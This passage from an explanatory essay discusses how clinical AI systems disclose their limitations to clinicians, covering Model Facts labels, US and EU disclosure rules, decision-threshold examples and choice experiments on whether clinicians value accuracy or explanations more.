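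External validation doesn't catch every error of this kind. The pneumonia network that ranked asthmatic patients as low risk would have passed at any hospital that gave those patients the same extra care. Reading a simpler model could have exposed the pattern, but this supports reading models before release more than it supports explaining each output afterwards.

Developers can also look for some hidden errors without examining the model's internal workings. Ploug and Holm suggest changing a patient's input data to see whether the output changes, or comparing outputs with those of other systems or of professionals. If a developer changes only the recorded ethnicity and the risk score changes, the model is using ethnicity. An unchanged score doesn't rule out the problem, because the model may still be using something closely related to ethnicity, such as the patient's address.

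### Whether doctors could meet the same standard

London's point that doctors' own judgment is often opaque leads to a common objection that expecting software to give reasons holds it to a standard doctors don't meet. If a hospital accepts a senior doctor's hunch, it seems inconsistent to reject a more accurate model for being opaque. Hatherley and colleagues regard this as a powerful argument against banning black boxes, but a readable model may still have advantages over a black box.

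Ploug and Holm accept that professionals are arguably black boxes too. They would let patients contest diagnoses by AI and by doctors, but with different information for each, since it makes no sense to ask for a doctor's training data. Ibrahim and Hudson reply that human decisions are imperfect but colleagues can still question them, by examining the circumstances and asking the doctor to explain and reflect on the decision.

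This reply is weak if it depends on doctors reporting their reasoning accurately, because a reason a doctor makes up afterwards is no more faithful than a bad post hoc explanation. But questioning can help even when the first answer is wrong. If a nurse tells the doctor that the woman takes beta-blockers, the doctor can reconsider. A risk score with no field for medication can't use that fact, however well it explains its first output. The difference is much smaller for a chat-based system, which can take the same correction and give a new answer.

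## The view that clinicians need to know where a system fails

In Ibrahim and Hudson's sepsis case, an explanation of the woman's low rating might have alerted somebody that her beta-blockers were hiding a fast pulse. A warning under every rating, such as "Less reliable in patients taking beta-blockers," might have done the same. A nurse who had seen her medication list could have used that warning in seconds, without knowing how the software arrived at her rating.

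On this third view, the most useful thing to tell clinicians is where a system fails. Somebody has to find this out by testing, as reliabilists want, and the clinician then applies it to an individual patient, as supporters of explanation want. But an overall accuracy figure can hide a group of patients for whom the system barely works, and an explanation of one output doesn't show how often similar outputs are wrong. Disclosing limitations can fill both gaps, provided that someone has found them.

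### What pathologists asked about a new tool

This view owes much to *Hello AI*, in which Cai, Winter and colleagues (2019) interviewed 21 pathologists before, during and after showing them a neural network's predictions for prostate cancer diagnosis. Before using the network, the pathologists wanted to be told its known strengths and limitations, its point of view, and what its developers had designed it to optimize. They wanted this information in addition to the reasons for particular predictions.

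They compared this to what they learn about colleagues they ask for a second opinion. A pathologist who knows that a colleague tends to grade borderline tumors severely will take that into account when the colleague calls one aggressive. Software can have a similar tendency. A tool tuned to miss as few cancers as possible will raise more false alarms than one tuned to balance missed cancers against false alarms, and a user who knows this will read a positive result differently.

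The study recorded what pathologists asked for in a laboratory, but did not test whether the answers made them more accurate. In a follow-up, *Onboarding Materials as Cross-functional Boundary Objects for Developing AI Assistants* (2021), Cai, Winter and colleagues wrote training materials for pathologists to read before using an AI assistant. They found that the materials changed how pathologists used the assistant, though not necessarily for the better.

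Clinicians in other specialties have asked for similar things. For *Understanding Clinicians' Informational Needs for AI-Driven Clinical Decision Support Systems*, Mingels, Piehl and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight Dutch clinicians, including oncologists, a cardiologist and a radiologist, and eight people who develop or introduce medical AI. Most wanted to compare the patient in front of them with the patients in the training data. They asked where the data came from, how many patients it covered, and whom the developers had left out. One clinician gave the example of a model that doesn't apply in pregnancy or to people with a body mass index over 30, and said that doctors lose sight of such limits in daily practice.

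Mingels and colleagues also describe a real case of misuse involving INFLUENCE, a tool that estimates the risk of breast cancer returning in patients who have completed curative treatment. Others used it to choose the first treatment, and it gave inadequate recommendations. Better accuracy in the intended patients would not have prevented this, because the users needed a different prediction from the one the tool makes.

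### A label modeled on drug packaging

A similar near miss at Duke University led to the best-known format for telling clinicians about a model's limits. A team there had built a model that predicted, at admission, whether a patient would die in the hospital. It performed well on past patients, at outside hospitals and in live use. The team meant it to prompt early conversations about goals of care and palliative care. During a discussion of workflow, someone asked whether it could also help decide who should go to intensive care.

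*Prospective and External Evaluation of a Machine Learning Model* includes a one-page fact sheet that warns against using the model to prioritize patients for intensive care or to limit their treatment. The model's predictions reflect the care that past patients received, which is also why the pneumonia network couldn't be used to decide which asthmatic patients to send home. Suppose intensive care cuts a patient's risk of death from 40% to 10%. A model trained on patients who received that care will predict 10%, so a doctor who gives beds to the patients with the highest predicted risk will turn this patient away.

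Sendak, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Presenting machine learning model information to clinical end users*, turned this into a general format, the "Model Facts" label. Their stated aim was for front-line clinicians to know how and when to use a model's output, and how and when not to. The one-page label follows the layout of product information for food, drugs and devices. It gives the model's name, version and location, a summary, the method for calculating the score, validation performance, directions for use, and warnings.

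The example label is for a sepsis model. It has four warnings:

- Do not use the model in settings where nobody has evaluated it.
- Do not use it after the patient's first episode of sepsis.
- Do not use it in an intensive care unit without further evaluation.
- Do not let it assign treatment automatically.

A clinician can check each of the first three against the patient or the ward without knowing machine learning. Sendak and colleagues contrast such information with the area under the curve (AUC), a common summary of accuracy, which they say does not help someone who has just received an alert decide what to do.

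They also want the label to show how the model performs in the local population, just as hospitals already publish which antibiotics work against the bacteria in their own area. A hospital that adopts the model would need a new label, and a committee like the ones that oversee medicines would have to approve it.

Sendak and colleagues offered the label as a starting point and asked others to test it. The drug labels that inspired it had been through several randomized trials, but theirs had not. The later evidence is limited and mixed. When Mingels and colleagues showed participants three formats, the first page of the Model Facts label was the most popular, but participants missed facts about the training data, including its size. The least popular format was the original model card, which Google introduced mainly for communication among developers. Mingels and colleagues also cite a study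 by Frey and colleagues in which participants didn't understand the Model Facts label's table of performance figures.

### When a limitation should change the decision

Knowing about a limitation helps a patient only if it can change what the clinician does. That depends on how sure the clinician needs to be before treating.

Let p be the probability that the patient has the disease. Treatment gives a patient who has it some benefit, and does a patient who doesn't have it some harm. The expected benefit of treating is p × benefit, and the expected harm is (1 − p) × harm. Treating is the better choice when the first is larger than the second, which happens when p is above a threshold t:

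t = harm / (harm + benefit)

If the benefit is 7 units and the harm is 3 units, then t is 3/10, and the clinician should treat anyone whose chance of disease is above 30%. The more dangerous the treatment, the higher the threshold.

Suppose that 10% of patients have the disease, and that an alert has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. In a group that was poorly represented in the training data, its sensitivity is 60% and its specificity is 80%.

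| Per 1,000 patients | Most patients | Poorly represented group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Patients with the disease | 100 | 100 |
| Correct alerts | 80 | 60 |
| False alerts | 90 | 180 |
| Chance that an alert is correct | 47% | 25% |
| Best action at a threshold of 30% | Treat | Do not treat on the alert alone |

A clinician who doesn't know about the limitation will treat every patient who has an alert. In the poorly represented group, treating those 240 patients produces 60 × 7 = 420 units of benefit and 180 × 3 = 540 units of harm. The group would have been better off if the clinician had ignored the alerts. Disclosing the limitation therefore reverses the right response to an alert that looks the same on the screen.

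Often the same disclosure should not change the decision. If the treatment is a cheap and safe drug, with a harm of 1 and a benefit of 9, the threshold is 10%, and the clinician should treat at both 25% and 47%. If the treatment is major surgery with a threshold of 60%, an alert isn't enough to justify operating in either group. The limitation reverses the decision only when the threshold lies between 25% and 47%. A clinician who ignores the alert whenever there is a warning will therefore fail to give the safe drug to some patients who should have had it.

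The effect also depends on which figure falls. If only the sensitivity drops to 60% and the specificity stays at 90%, there are 60 correct alerts and 90 false ones. The chance of disease after an alert is then 40%, still above the 30% threshold. The lower sensitivity mainly affects patients without an alert, because the system now misses 40 cases instead of 20. A clinician who is told only that the system is "less accurate in patients with kidney disease" can't tell these situations apart.

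The disease may also be more common in the group that was poorly represented in the training data. If 20% of that group had the disease, the system would give 120 correct alerts and 160 false ones per 1,000 patients, so an alert would mean a 43% chance of disease. Treating would then be right despite the limitation.

In the original example, the chance of disease without an alert is 2.4% for most patients and 5.3% for those in the poorly represented group. Both figures are far below the 30% threshold for treatment, so the clinician should not treat. But if the next step is a harmless blood test that is worth doing above 4%, the disclosure matters again, because it gives the clinician a reason to test patients in the poorly represented group even without an alert.

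### Notices that give no figure

Developers often have too few patients from a group to measure accuracy in it, so they can say only that the system is untested there. Clinicians can still use the threshold. In most patients, the alert is eight times as common among those with the disease (80%) as among those without it (10%). To raise a patient's chance of disease from 10% to the 30% threshold, the alert needs to be only about 3.9 times as common. Clinicians can therefore ask whether the alert could plausibly have lost more than half its strength in the untested group. In the example it has, because the alert is only three times as common among patients in the group who have the disease (60%) as among those who don't (20%).

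Few clinicians would do this calculation during a shift, and they shouldn't have to. A developer or hospital committee can do it once and turn the result into an instruction, such as "In patients with kidney disease, confirm with a second test before treating." That would be more useful than a statement about what the training data contained, which leaves the clinician to work out its implications.

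Such an instruction can't cover everything, because thresholds vary between patients. If a history of bleeding raises the harm of blood thinners from 3 to 7, the threshold rises to 50%, and a 47% chance of disease after an alert no longer justifies treatment, even in a well-represented patient. The clinician still has to weigh such facts, and sometimes they will matter more than the limitation.

### What the rules require

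The United States came closest to requiring model cards through its certification program for electronic health records. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), part of the federal health department, runs the program. Over 96% of US hospitals use certified records, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026). The HTI-1 rule, completed in late 2023, required developers of certified record systems to disclose 31 "source attributes" for the predictive tools they supply. These included the training data, external validation, fairness testing and plans for updates.

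HTI-1 addressed limits directly by requiring developers to describe out-of-scope uses. HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024) notes that users had to have access to a plain-language description through direct display, a drill-down menu or a link. A developer could therefore comply without displaying the description next to the prediction. ONC's *DSI Benefits for Clinicians* (2024), a leaflet about the rule, advised clinicians to ask their managers and software suppliers to "show me the source attributes!"

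These duties end on December 28, 2026, when developers of certified records will no longer have to supply the source attributes or follow the rule's process for managing the risks of predictive tools. ONC proposed removing the duties in December 2025, in a rule called HTI-5, and published the final version on October 28, 2026. It dropped many of the other cuts it had proposed but went ahead with this one, according to the National Law Review's *ONC Finalizes a Significantly Narrower Rule for Health IT Certification* (2026). Hospitals can still demand the information in their contracts. ONC may return to AI oversight in its next rule, according to The Legal 500's *HTI-5 Promotes Deregulatory Certification Actions, Leaves Information Blocking Rules Untouched* (2026), but it is unclear whether that would bring back any disclosure duty.

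The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that counts as a medical device, and manufacturers describe its limitations mainly in the labeling. Hekler and Buettner (2026), in *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI*, note that the agency's January 2025 draft guidance calls transparency and explainability "important factors" but doesn't require them. The Regulatory Review cites a 2025 analysis that found that most of the public summaries manufacturers file for clearance lack details of study design, sample size and patient demographics.

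Much decision support software doesn't go through FDA review. A 2016 law exempts some software that doesn't analyze images if clinicians can independently review the basis for its recommendations. This condition is closer to requiring developers to explain the recommendations than to requiring them to disclose where the software fails. The FDA's guidance on the exemption, revised in January 2026, recommends describing how the developers validated the software, but it isn't binding. Hekler and Buettner list Epic's widely used sepsis model as one that needed no FDA review before hospitals used it. The model later proved to have poor external validity.

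The European Union's AI Act goes furthest in requiring developers to disclose a system's limitations, but they don't have to comply yet. Most medical AI falls into the Act's high-risk class, and Article 13 requires instructions for use with every high-risk system. According to Hekler and Buettner, these must cover the system's performance limitations, known risks to health, performance for specific patient populations, and the input data it needs. The instructions go to the "deployer," which is usually a hospital. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amendment had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices.

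Developers can also use voluntary formats. The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, publishes a model card that developers can fill in for prospective buyers. *‘Model Facts’ v2 label for HTI-1 compliance* describes how the Duke Institute for Health Innovation, where the Model Facts label began, revised it to meet HTI-1. Both formats remain available after HTI-1's requirements end, but US developers will have less reason to complete them unless customers insist.

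| Source of disclosure | Status in December 2026 | Who receives it | Does it reach the bedside? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HTI-1 source attributes | Required until December 28, 2026 | Users of certified health records | Only if they open a menu or link, unless the developer displays it |
| FDA guidance | Not binding | Buyers and users, through labeling | Depends on the manufacturer |
| Article 13 of the EU AI Act | Duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | The hospital or practice that uses the system | Only if the hospital passes it on |
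| Coalition for Health AI model card | Voluntary | Mainly hospitals choosing a product | Only if the hospital passes it on |

None of these requires a developer to show a limitation next to the output for a patient in the affected group.

### Whether anyone reads the warnings

ONC proposed abandoning its own rule mainly because clinicians ignored the information. In the Federal Register (2025), it cited developers' reports that most clinical users lack the time or technical background to engage with source attributes. It added that it had no public evidence that any doctor, nurse or administrator had opened one. ONC had predicted that better-informed choices of sepsis software could save up to $3 billion over ten years, but it found no sign of those savings. It concluded that it had been wrong to assume the information would be valuable to hospitals and clinicians.

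That conclusion is stronger than the evidence for it. The attributes had been available for only about a year, and the public can't see how often clinicians follow links inside a hospital's records system. The reports of disuse came from developers, who also complained that the rule was burdensome and that competitors outside the certification program didn't have to follow it. But other evidence suggests the developers were right about busy clinicians. The clinicians Mingels and colleagues interviewed expected their colleagues to skip or forget disclaimers. In the cancer experiment by Hussain and colleagues, physicians often switched to the model's treatment before reading about its training or validation, and most of those who did read about the validation couldn't describe it afterwards.

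In an opinion piece in The Regulatory Review, the founder of a company called Precoh replies that the disclosures were mainly for hospital purchasers, compliance staff and quality committees, rather than bedside clinicians. These groups needed them to compare products and audit the ones in use, according to the piece. This doesn't fit well with ONC's leaflet, which addressed clinicians directly, but it is a good argument for keeping the disclosures. A committee that learns that a sepsis model performs poorly in kidney patients can switch off the alert for them or add a confirmatory test, so individual clinicians don't have to remember the limitation.

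Hospitals seem to agree that the information is worth having. TechTarget's *Industry groups weigh in on HTI-5 proposed rule* reports that the American Hospital Association asked ONC to keep the decision-support requirements as they were. The California Attorney General (2026) also wrote to ONC about the plan, arguing that model cards help reveal whether a tool could produce biased or incorrect conclusions. Hospitals may ask to keep a disclosure without using it, and nobody seems to have counted how many rejected or changed a tool because of one. But the requests are evidence against ONC's claim that hospitals had no use for the information.

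Showing a warning only for the patients it applies to could also help. If 5% of patients have kidney disease, software that checks the record would show a warning about kidney disease with roughly one alert in 20. Even so, the clinicians in the Dutch interviews were divided about pop-ups, because they already see so many.

Some of the AI experts in those interviews preferred to block predictions outside a model's scope, which works even if clinicians don't read its stated limitations. Several clinicians objected that they could judge the scope themselves. One said that a strict age limit would exclude the wrong patients, because some people of 72 function better than their age suggests while others in their 60s function like someone over 80. The threshold example partly supports the clinicians. Blocking the alert in the poorly represented group would protect patients from a risky treatment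 with a threshold of 30%, but it would also remove a useful prompt for a safe one with a threshold of 10%. Blocking makes most sense where the prediction is for a different question altogether, as with INFLUENCE and first treatments.

### Whether warnings shift the blame

A more serious objection is that disclosure shifts responsibility from a system's developers to the clinicians who use it. Adding a sentence about a limitation to the manual costs a developer almost nothing, while collecting enough data to make the model work for another group of patients can be very expensive. If a patient is then harmed, the developer can point to that sentence, and the clinician, who saw only an ordinary alert, has to explain why they followed it.

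AI experts told Mingels and colleagues that developers often underuse the limitations section or fill it in too loosely. One said that developers without much clinical background find it very hard to judge which limitations are critical. A warning such as "Performance may vary, so always use clinical judgment" doesn't tell clinicians where the system is likely to fail.

But clinicians are normally still responsible for the decision when this information is withheld, and without the warning they are less likely to get it right. Hospital and clinician groups similarly objected that HTI-5, by ending standard disclosures, would shift the work of vetting AI onto healthcare providers. Providers would have to get the facts from each supplier separately, and a small hospital has little bargaining power with a large software company.

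A specific limitation can also put responsibility on the developer. A label stating that the model is untested in patients with kidney disease implies that it has been tested in other patients, and a hospital can hold the developer to the figures for those patients. Sendak and colleagues complained in 2020 that nobody expected the people who develop and promote models to provide instructions for use or to answer for the consequences of inappropriate use. They saw the label as a way to make instructions expected. Making developers and promoters answer for the consequences would take liability rules, including rules for limitations that a developer could have found with reasonable testing but didn't look for.

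Even if everyone reads and follows a warning, the affected patients remain worse off than others. In the threshold example, treating on the alert produces a net gain of 290 units per 1,000 patients in the well-represented population and a net loss of 120 in the poorly represented group. A good warning prevents that loss, but those patients still don't benefit from the alert until someone improves the model for them.

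## What clinicians choose when reliability and explanation compete

All three views are about what clinicians need, which may differ from what they want. Their preferences matter too, because clinicians can refuse to use a system or ignore its outputs. Importance ratings are a poor guide to these preferences, so some researchers have made clinicians choose between hypothetical AI systems, none of which is best at everything.

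Studies disagree about what matters most to clinicians. Accuracy came first in some experiments and time savings or ease of use in others, and in one study of trust ratings, explanations mattered far more than accuracy. The results differ partly because researchers offered clinicians different ranges of accuracy. Clinicians strongly resist a system that is less accurate than current practice, but among systems that are at least as accurate, an explanation can matter as much to them as a further gain in accuracy.

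### How a discrete choice experiment works

In a discrete choice experiment, people repeatedly choose between products that differ on several features. A radiologist might choose between system A, which finds 90% of cancers and gives no explanations, and system B, which finds 86% and explains each result. The radiologist answers perhaps ten or fifteen such questions, each with different figures.

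Researchers assume that each product has a certain value to the person choosing, called its utility. The part of it that they can measure is a weighted sum of the product's features:

V = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Each x describes a feature, such as the sensitivity in percent, or 1 for a product with explanations and 0 for one without. Each β is the weight of that feature. People don't always choose the product with the higher V, because they also respond to things the researchers didn't measure, and sometimes they misread a question. The standard model treats all this as random and gives the probability that someone chooses product j as

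P(j) = exp(Vⱼ) / Σ exp(Vₖ)

where exp(V) is the number e (about 2.718) raised to the power V, and the sum covers every product on offer. Two products with equal V each have a 50% chance. If one leads by 1, its chance is 73%, and if it leads by 2, its chance is 88%.

Suppose each percentage point of sensitivity above 86% adds 0.1 to the score and an explanation adds 0.5. Then A scores 0.4, B scores 0.5, and the radiologist has a 52% chance of choosing B. In a real experiment, the researchers know what people chose and look for the weights that make those choices most likely. The weights show how much of one feature people would give up for another. In this example, an explanation is worth five percentage points of sensitivity, because 0.5 / 0.1 = 5.

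Researchers usually rank the features by relative importance. For each feature, they take the difference in utility between its best and worst levels and divide it by the sum of these differences for all features.

*Physicians’ preferences and willingness to pay for artificial intelligence-based assistance tools* (von Wedel and Hagist, 2022) applies these formulas to the choices of 114 German radiologists. Each answered ten questions, choosing one of two tools or neither. The least attractive tool made MRI scans 10% faster, left the image quality unchanged and cost €9 per scan. Its utility was −2.57, and the utility of choosing neither tool was −1.45. The chance that a radiologist would choose the tool over nothing was therefore

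exp(−2.57) / (exp(−2.57) + exp(−1.45)) = 0.077 / (0.077 + 0.235) = 25%

Better quality would raise this to 35%, a 50% time saving would raise it to 43%, and a price of €3 would raise it to 46%.

Time savings had a relative importance of 38%, the type of application 32%, quality 22% and the type of provider 8%. These figures exclude price. If it were included, price would rank first at 31% and time savings would fall to 26%. The tools didn't differ in whether they gave explanations, so this experiment can't show how much radiologists value explanations.

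### Why the range on offer matters

An attribute's relative importance also depends on how far apart its best and worst levels are. Suppose two researchers study the clinician in the invented example, who values each point of sensitivity at 0.1 and an explanation at 0.5. One offers sensitivities from 86% to 90%, and the other from 80% to 95%.

| | Sensitivity from 86% to 90% | Sensitivity from 80% to 95% |
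| --- | --- | --- |
| Utility range of sensitivity | 4 × 0.1 = 0.4 | 15 × 0.1 = 1.5 |
| Utility range of explanation | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Relative importance of sensitivity | 44% | 75% |
| Relative importance of explanation | 56% | 25% |

The first researcher would report that explanations matter more than sensitivity, and the second that sensitivity matters three times as much as explanations. Both would be right about the products they offered. The clinician's preferences are the same in both cases, with an explanation worth five points of sensitivity.

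*Preferences for AI-Enabled Health Care Technologies* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of 28 choice experiments, cites a study in which diagnostic accuracy ranged from 60% to 100% and the time to a diagnosis was 0, 15 or 30 minutes. The wide range for accuracy could have made time look less important than it was.

Von Wedel and Hagist had planned to include tools whose quality was worse than a radiologist's. They dropped that level after testing the questions on five radiologists, who avoided these tools whatever else they offered. The final experiment included only tools of equal or better quality, so time savings ranked first only after the tools radiologists found unacceptable had been excluded.

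### Primary care providers and breast cancer screening

Hendrix (2020), in *Using Health Economics Tools to Enhance the Clinical Utility*, studied when 91 US physicians and nurse practitioners in primary care would recommend AI for breast cancer screening. In each of 15 questions, they compared two AI products and could also say they preferred a radiologist working alone. Hendrix told them in a note that the average US radiologist misses about 15% of cancers and raises a false alarm for 11% of women without cancer. The lowest AI sensitivity offered, 85%, was therefore no better than the average radiologist's.

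Hendrix expected sensitivity and understandable decisions to matter most. Sensitivity did come first, but transparency came third, slightly behind specificity. The average weights give these results:

| Feature | Worst and best levels | Utility range | Relative importance | Relative importance if sensitivity starts at 89% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity | 85%; 94% | 2.68 | 28% | 15% |
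| Specificity | 85%; 94% | 1.68 | 18% | 21% |
| Transparency | Nobody understands the rationale; clinicians understand it | 1.56 | 16% | 19% |
| Supporting evidence | Observational data only; randomized trial | 1.24 | 13% | 15% |
| Radiologist's role | Reviews no images; reviews all images | 1.16 | 12% | 14% |
| Diversity of training data | Represents 50% of patients well; represents 100% well | 1.16 | 12% | 14% |

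The last column uses the same weights but leaves out products with a sensitivity of 85%, which makes transparency count for more than sensitivity. Raising sensitivity from 85% to 89% was worth 1.46 to these clinicians, but the larger increase from 89% to 94% was worth only 1.22. They seem to have cared most that the AI was better than a radiologist, and somewhat less about how much better.

Suppose two products are the same except that one finds 94% of cancers but nobody can understand its decisions, and the other finds 89% and clinicians can understand it. The weights predict that 58% of clinicians would choose the understandable one. If it found only 85% of cancers, 25% would choose it. The weights aren't precise enough to be sure of the narrow majority in the first case, but the drop to 25% shows that the choice depends heavily on how much accuracy clinicians would have to give up.

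Nearly all of the 91 participants were willing to make some trade of this kind. Two always chose the product with higher sensitivity, one always chose the product with higher specificity, and four always preferred the radiologist alone.

The middle level of transparency was a rationale that only AI experts could understand. Moving from no transparency to this level was worth 0.75, and moving from there to a rationale clinicians could understand was worth another 0.81. Nearly half the value of transparency came from AI experts being able to understand the system, even if clinicians couldn't. This fits the earlier argument that the people who most need to inspect a model are often those who build or audit it.

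Clinicians also cared what kind of study the product's accuracy figures came from. They valued a randomized trial 1.24 more than observational data alone, which is not far below the value they placed on full transparency. Adding observational data to a trial made no difference. Reliabilists also want evidence from trials before they trust a system.

Averages hide large differences between clinicians. Hendrix used a latent class model, which sorts people into groups with similar weights, and found three groups:

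| Group | Share of participants | Importance of sensitivity | Importance of transparency | Most important feature |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensitivity First | 45% | 37% | 15% | Sensitivity |
| Against AI Autonomy | 24% | 19% | 13% | Radiologist's role (25%) |
| Uncertain Trade-Offs | 31% | 17% | 17% | Diversity of training data (20%) |

(The journal version, published in 2021, puts the shares at 41%, 24% and 35%.)

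Only the first group clearly put sensitivity ahead of everything else. The second mainly wanted a radiologist to check every image, which is a different safeguard from high accuracy or an explanation. The third group valued the features so similarly that their order means little. Still, it valued diversity in the training data at least as much as sensitivity, which is notable because developers might disclose gaps in the training data as a limitation.

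These clinicians were deciding whether to recommend a type of screening. They would not normally read the mammogram themselves, so they would have little use for an explanation of why the AI marked a particular spot. A radiologist might value such an explanation more. The sample may also be unusual, because 69 of the 91 clinicians joined through other participants or contacts rather than by answering a mailed invitation.

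### Radiologists and radiation oncology professionals

In *Radiologist preferences for artificial intelligence-based decision support during screening mammography interpretation* (Hendrix, Lowry and colleagues, 2022), 66 US radiologists chose between tools that detect breast cancer, and then between tools that predict who will develop it. They could also choose to work without AI. For detection, they preferred a tool with 94% sensitivity that marked fewer than 25% of examinations. They also wanted to see its marks only after finishing their own review, which would keep the software from influencing their initial opinion.

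Allegretto's trade press article *Breast radiologists interested in using AI, but with a catch* gives a 95% probability that radiologists would be interested in a tool with that balance of sensitivity and marked examinations, and 92.5% for a tool that showed its marks after the radiologist's review. In the risk prediction experiment, radiologists preferred a model that used both mammograms and clinical data, with a probability of 51%.

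Between 46% and 60% of the radiologists intended to adopt the tools whatever their features. Another 26% to 33% were enthusiastic about AI but would be put off by a tool that lacked the features they wanted. Developers have most to gain from learning what this second group wants, since the first would adopt the tools anyway.

The study's findings on explanations are less clear. Zhang and colleagues record explainability as a feature of the detection experiment and rank effectiveness first, but their table lists presentation format as the least important feature of both experiments while also recording that neither experiment included that feature. Effectiveness probably did come first, given the other results, but how much more it mattered than explanations is uncertain.

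The clearest evidence comes from *Artificial intelligence in radiation therapy treatment planning* (Lewandowska, Street and colleagues, 2024), a survey of 82 Australian professionals, of whom 52% were radiation therapists, 29% medical physicists and 11% radiation oncologists. Part of planning radiation therapy is outlining the healthy organs around a tumor so that the treatment can spare them. Participants chose between AI systems that differed in whether their outlines were less, equally or more precise than manual ones, how much time they saved, whether they needed a clinician's approval, how well they fitted with existing software, and how much they explained.

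There were three levels of explanation. A black box gave none, a basic explanation summarized the system's reasoning, and an in-depth explanation also described the system's algorithms and data sources.

Lewandowska and colleagues report that participants cared most about saving time, then about explanations, and then about improved accuracy. Zhang and colleagues nevertheless list effectiveness as the most important feature in this experiment. Both rankings are defensible, because they treat the possibility of reduced accuracy differently:

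| Feature | Relative importance with all levels | Relative importance without reduced accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy | 44% | 16% |
| Time | 26% | 39% |
| Explanation | 14% | 20% |
| Fit with existing software | 9% | 13% |
| Need for approval | 8% | 12% |

Participants strongly disliked reduced accuracy, so accuracy was by far the most important factor when the comparison included systems less accurate than manual outlining. Among systems at least as accurate as manual outlining, accuracy mattered less than either time or explanations.

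The researchers also converted these preferences into minutes per patient. Participants would accept a less accurate system only if it saved 111 minutes. They would accept a system that took 43 minutes longer if it was more accurate than manual outlining, and one that took 59 minutes longer if it gave basic explanations. They valued an explanation about half as much as avoiding a reduction in accuracy. They valued it somewhat more than an improvement in accuracy, but that difference is small enough to be due to chance.

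On average, in-depth explanations were worth 56 minutes, about the same as basic ones, but this average combines two groups with different preferences. About 74% of participants preferred basic explanations and cared mostly about accuracy and time. The other 26% preferred in-depth explanations. For this group, explanations mattered more than accuracy even with the less accurate systems included, with a relative importance of 35% compared with 21% by the same calculation as before.

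A developer following the average would give everyone a basic explanation and disappoint a quarter of these professionals. Linking to a longer explanation would suit both groups. But with only 82 participants, the size of the smaller group is uncertain, and the researchers couldn't determine what kinds of professionals belonged to it. People interested in AI were probably more likely to take part, and 54% of the participants already used AI at work.

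### What the experiments show together

Zhang and colleagues reviewed 30 uses of AI and found that effectiveness ranked first in 17, but most of the experiments asked patients or the public. Their table lists eight experiments with clinicians, and effectiveness ranked first in four. Those four are the three experiments by Hendrix and colleagues and the one on radiation therapy, where the ranking depends on the less accurate systems. In the other four, clinicians cared most about interaction (twice), response time and presentation format.

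Only three of the clinician studies offered both effectiveness and explanations, and effectiveness ranks first in the table for all three. The evidence that clinicians value accuracy above explanations therefore comes from 239 people. Among the primary care providers, the finding holds for the full range of products but not for the most sensitive ones. In radiation therapy, it holds only if some systems are worse than manual work. For the radiologists, it depends on the review's doubtful table.

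In a larger experiment with 362 clinicians in Ghana, interaction came first and effectiveness last. Zhang and colleagues' review classifies two of the six features as effectiveness, so the last place may belong to only one of them. The experiment comes from *Algorithm aversion to mobile clinical decision support among clinicians*, in which Egala and Liang (2024) studied why clinicians avoid algorithms for clinical decisions. They mention opacity, inconsistency and inaccuracy as causes, but Zhang and colleagues record no explainability feature in the experiment.

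It would be wrong to conclude that Ghanaian clinicians don't mind inaccurate software. If the most and least effective apps were close together, even clinicians who cared a lot about accuracy would have had little reason to choose on that basis. The result does show that effectiveness isn't the deciding feature in every choice clinicians face. This fits a broader pattern in the review, where performance mattered most in six of seven diagnostic uses, but usability mattered most in four of seven uses in decision support. (These counts include experiments with the public.)

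All these results are stated preferences. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier research in which choice experiments correctly predicted more than 93% of choices, but none of the studies they reviewed compared survey choices with choices in practice. Giving up an hour per patient for an explanation might be much harder in a department with a waiting list than on a questionnaire.

Payment can also affect these choices. Von Wedel and Hagist note that German outpatient radiologists earn more for doing more scans, but little extra for doing them better. They suggest that this may be why time savings came ahead of quality, and that radiologists might value quality more if insurers paid for it.

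### Why explanations won in a study of trust

Ríos-Díaz (2026) found a very different result among 275 Spanish health professionals, who read short descriptions of AI systems and rated their trust in them. Explainability had an effect of 0.63 on the ratings, and stated accuracy only 0.10. At least three things could account for the conflict with the choice experiments.

The first possible reason is the range of accuracy. In both experiments that allow the comparison, leaving out the least accurate products reverses the order, and explanations come out ahead of accuracy by a factor of about 1.3. Among the primary care providers, full transparency was then worth 1.56 and the remaining gain in sensitivity 1.22. In radiation therapy, an explanation was worth 1.46 and improved accuracy 1.15. The same could have happened with the Spanish professionals if they read only about systems that seemed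 accurate enough. But their ratings differ by a factor of six, so this could be the whole reason only if the stated accuracies were very close together.

The second is that the descriptions contained five cues about the process behind an output and only three about outcomes. This could have encouraged people to think about process, and it would also skew the totals if someone added up the effects in each category. In Hendrix's experiment, for example, four of the six features concerned how accurate the product was or how well its developers had trained and tested it. Together they account for 71% of the total importance, compared with 16% for transparency, but that comparison is unfair because transparency was a single feature. In the Spanish study, there were 1.7 times as many cues about process as about outcomes, which is again much less than six.

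The third is the difference between rating and choosing. Someone who rates one system at a time can reward it for an explanation without giving up any accuracy. An accuracy figure such as 90% is also hard to judge alone, while anyone can see whether a system provides explanations. Hendrix's participants saw two products side by side, with a note on how well radiologists perform, and both made the accuracy figures easier to use. Trusting a system is also different from wanting to adopt it, since a clinician might reasonably put more trust in a transparent system but still prefer the one that finds more cancers.

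This third reason probably explains much of the remaining gap, but the evidence for it is indirect. People's answers to direct questions don't always contradict their choices. When Lewandowska and colleagues asked participants afterwards which features they had considered, the most common answers were accuracy and workload, consistent with their choices. A better test would be to have the same clinicians rate a set of systems and choose between them, using the same accuracy figures each time.

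### Surveys in which nobody had to choose

Much of the evidence that clinicians want explanations comes from questions that involve no trade-off. Diprose and colleagues surveyed 170 physicians in New Zealand, and 88% preferred AI with explanations. This shows that most of them see some value in explanations, but not how much, because a physician who would give up ten points of sensitivity for an explanation would answer the same way as one who would give up almost nothing. Hendrix, who cites the 88% figure, concludes that primary care providers value understandable AI, but that high accuracy or diverse training data can make up for a lack of understandability.

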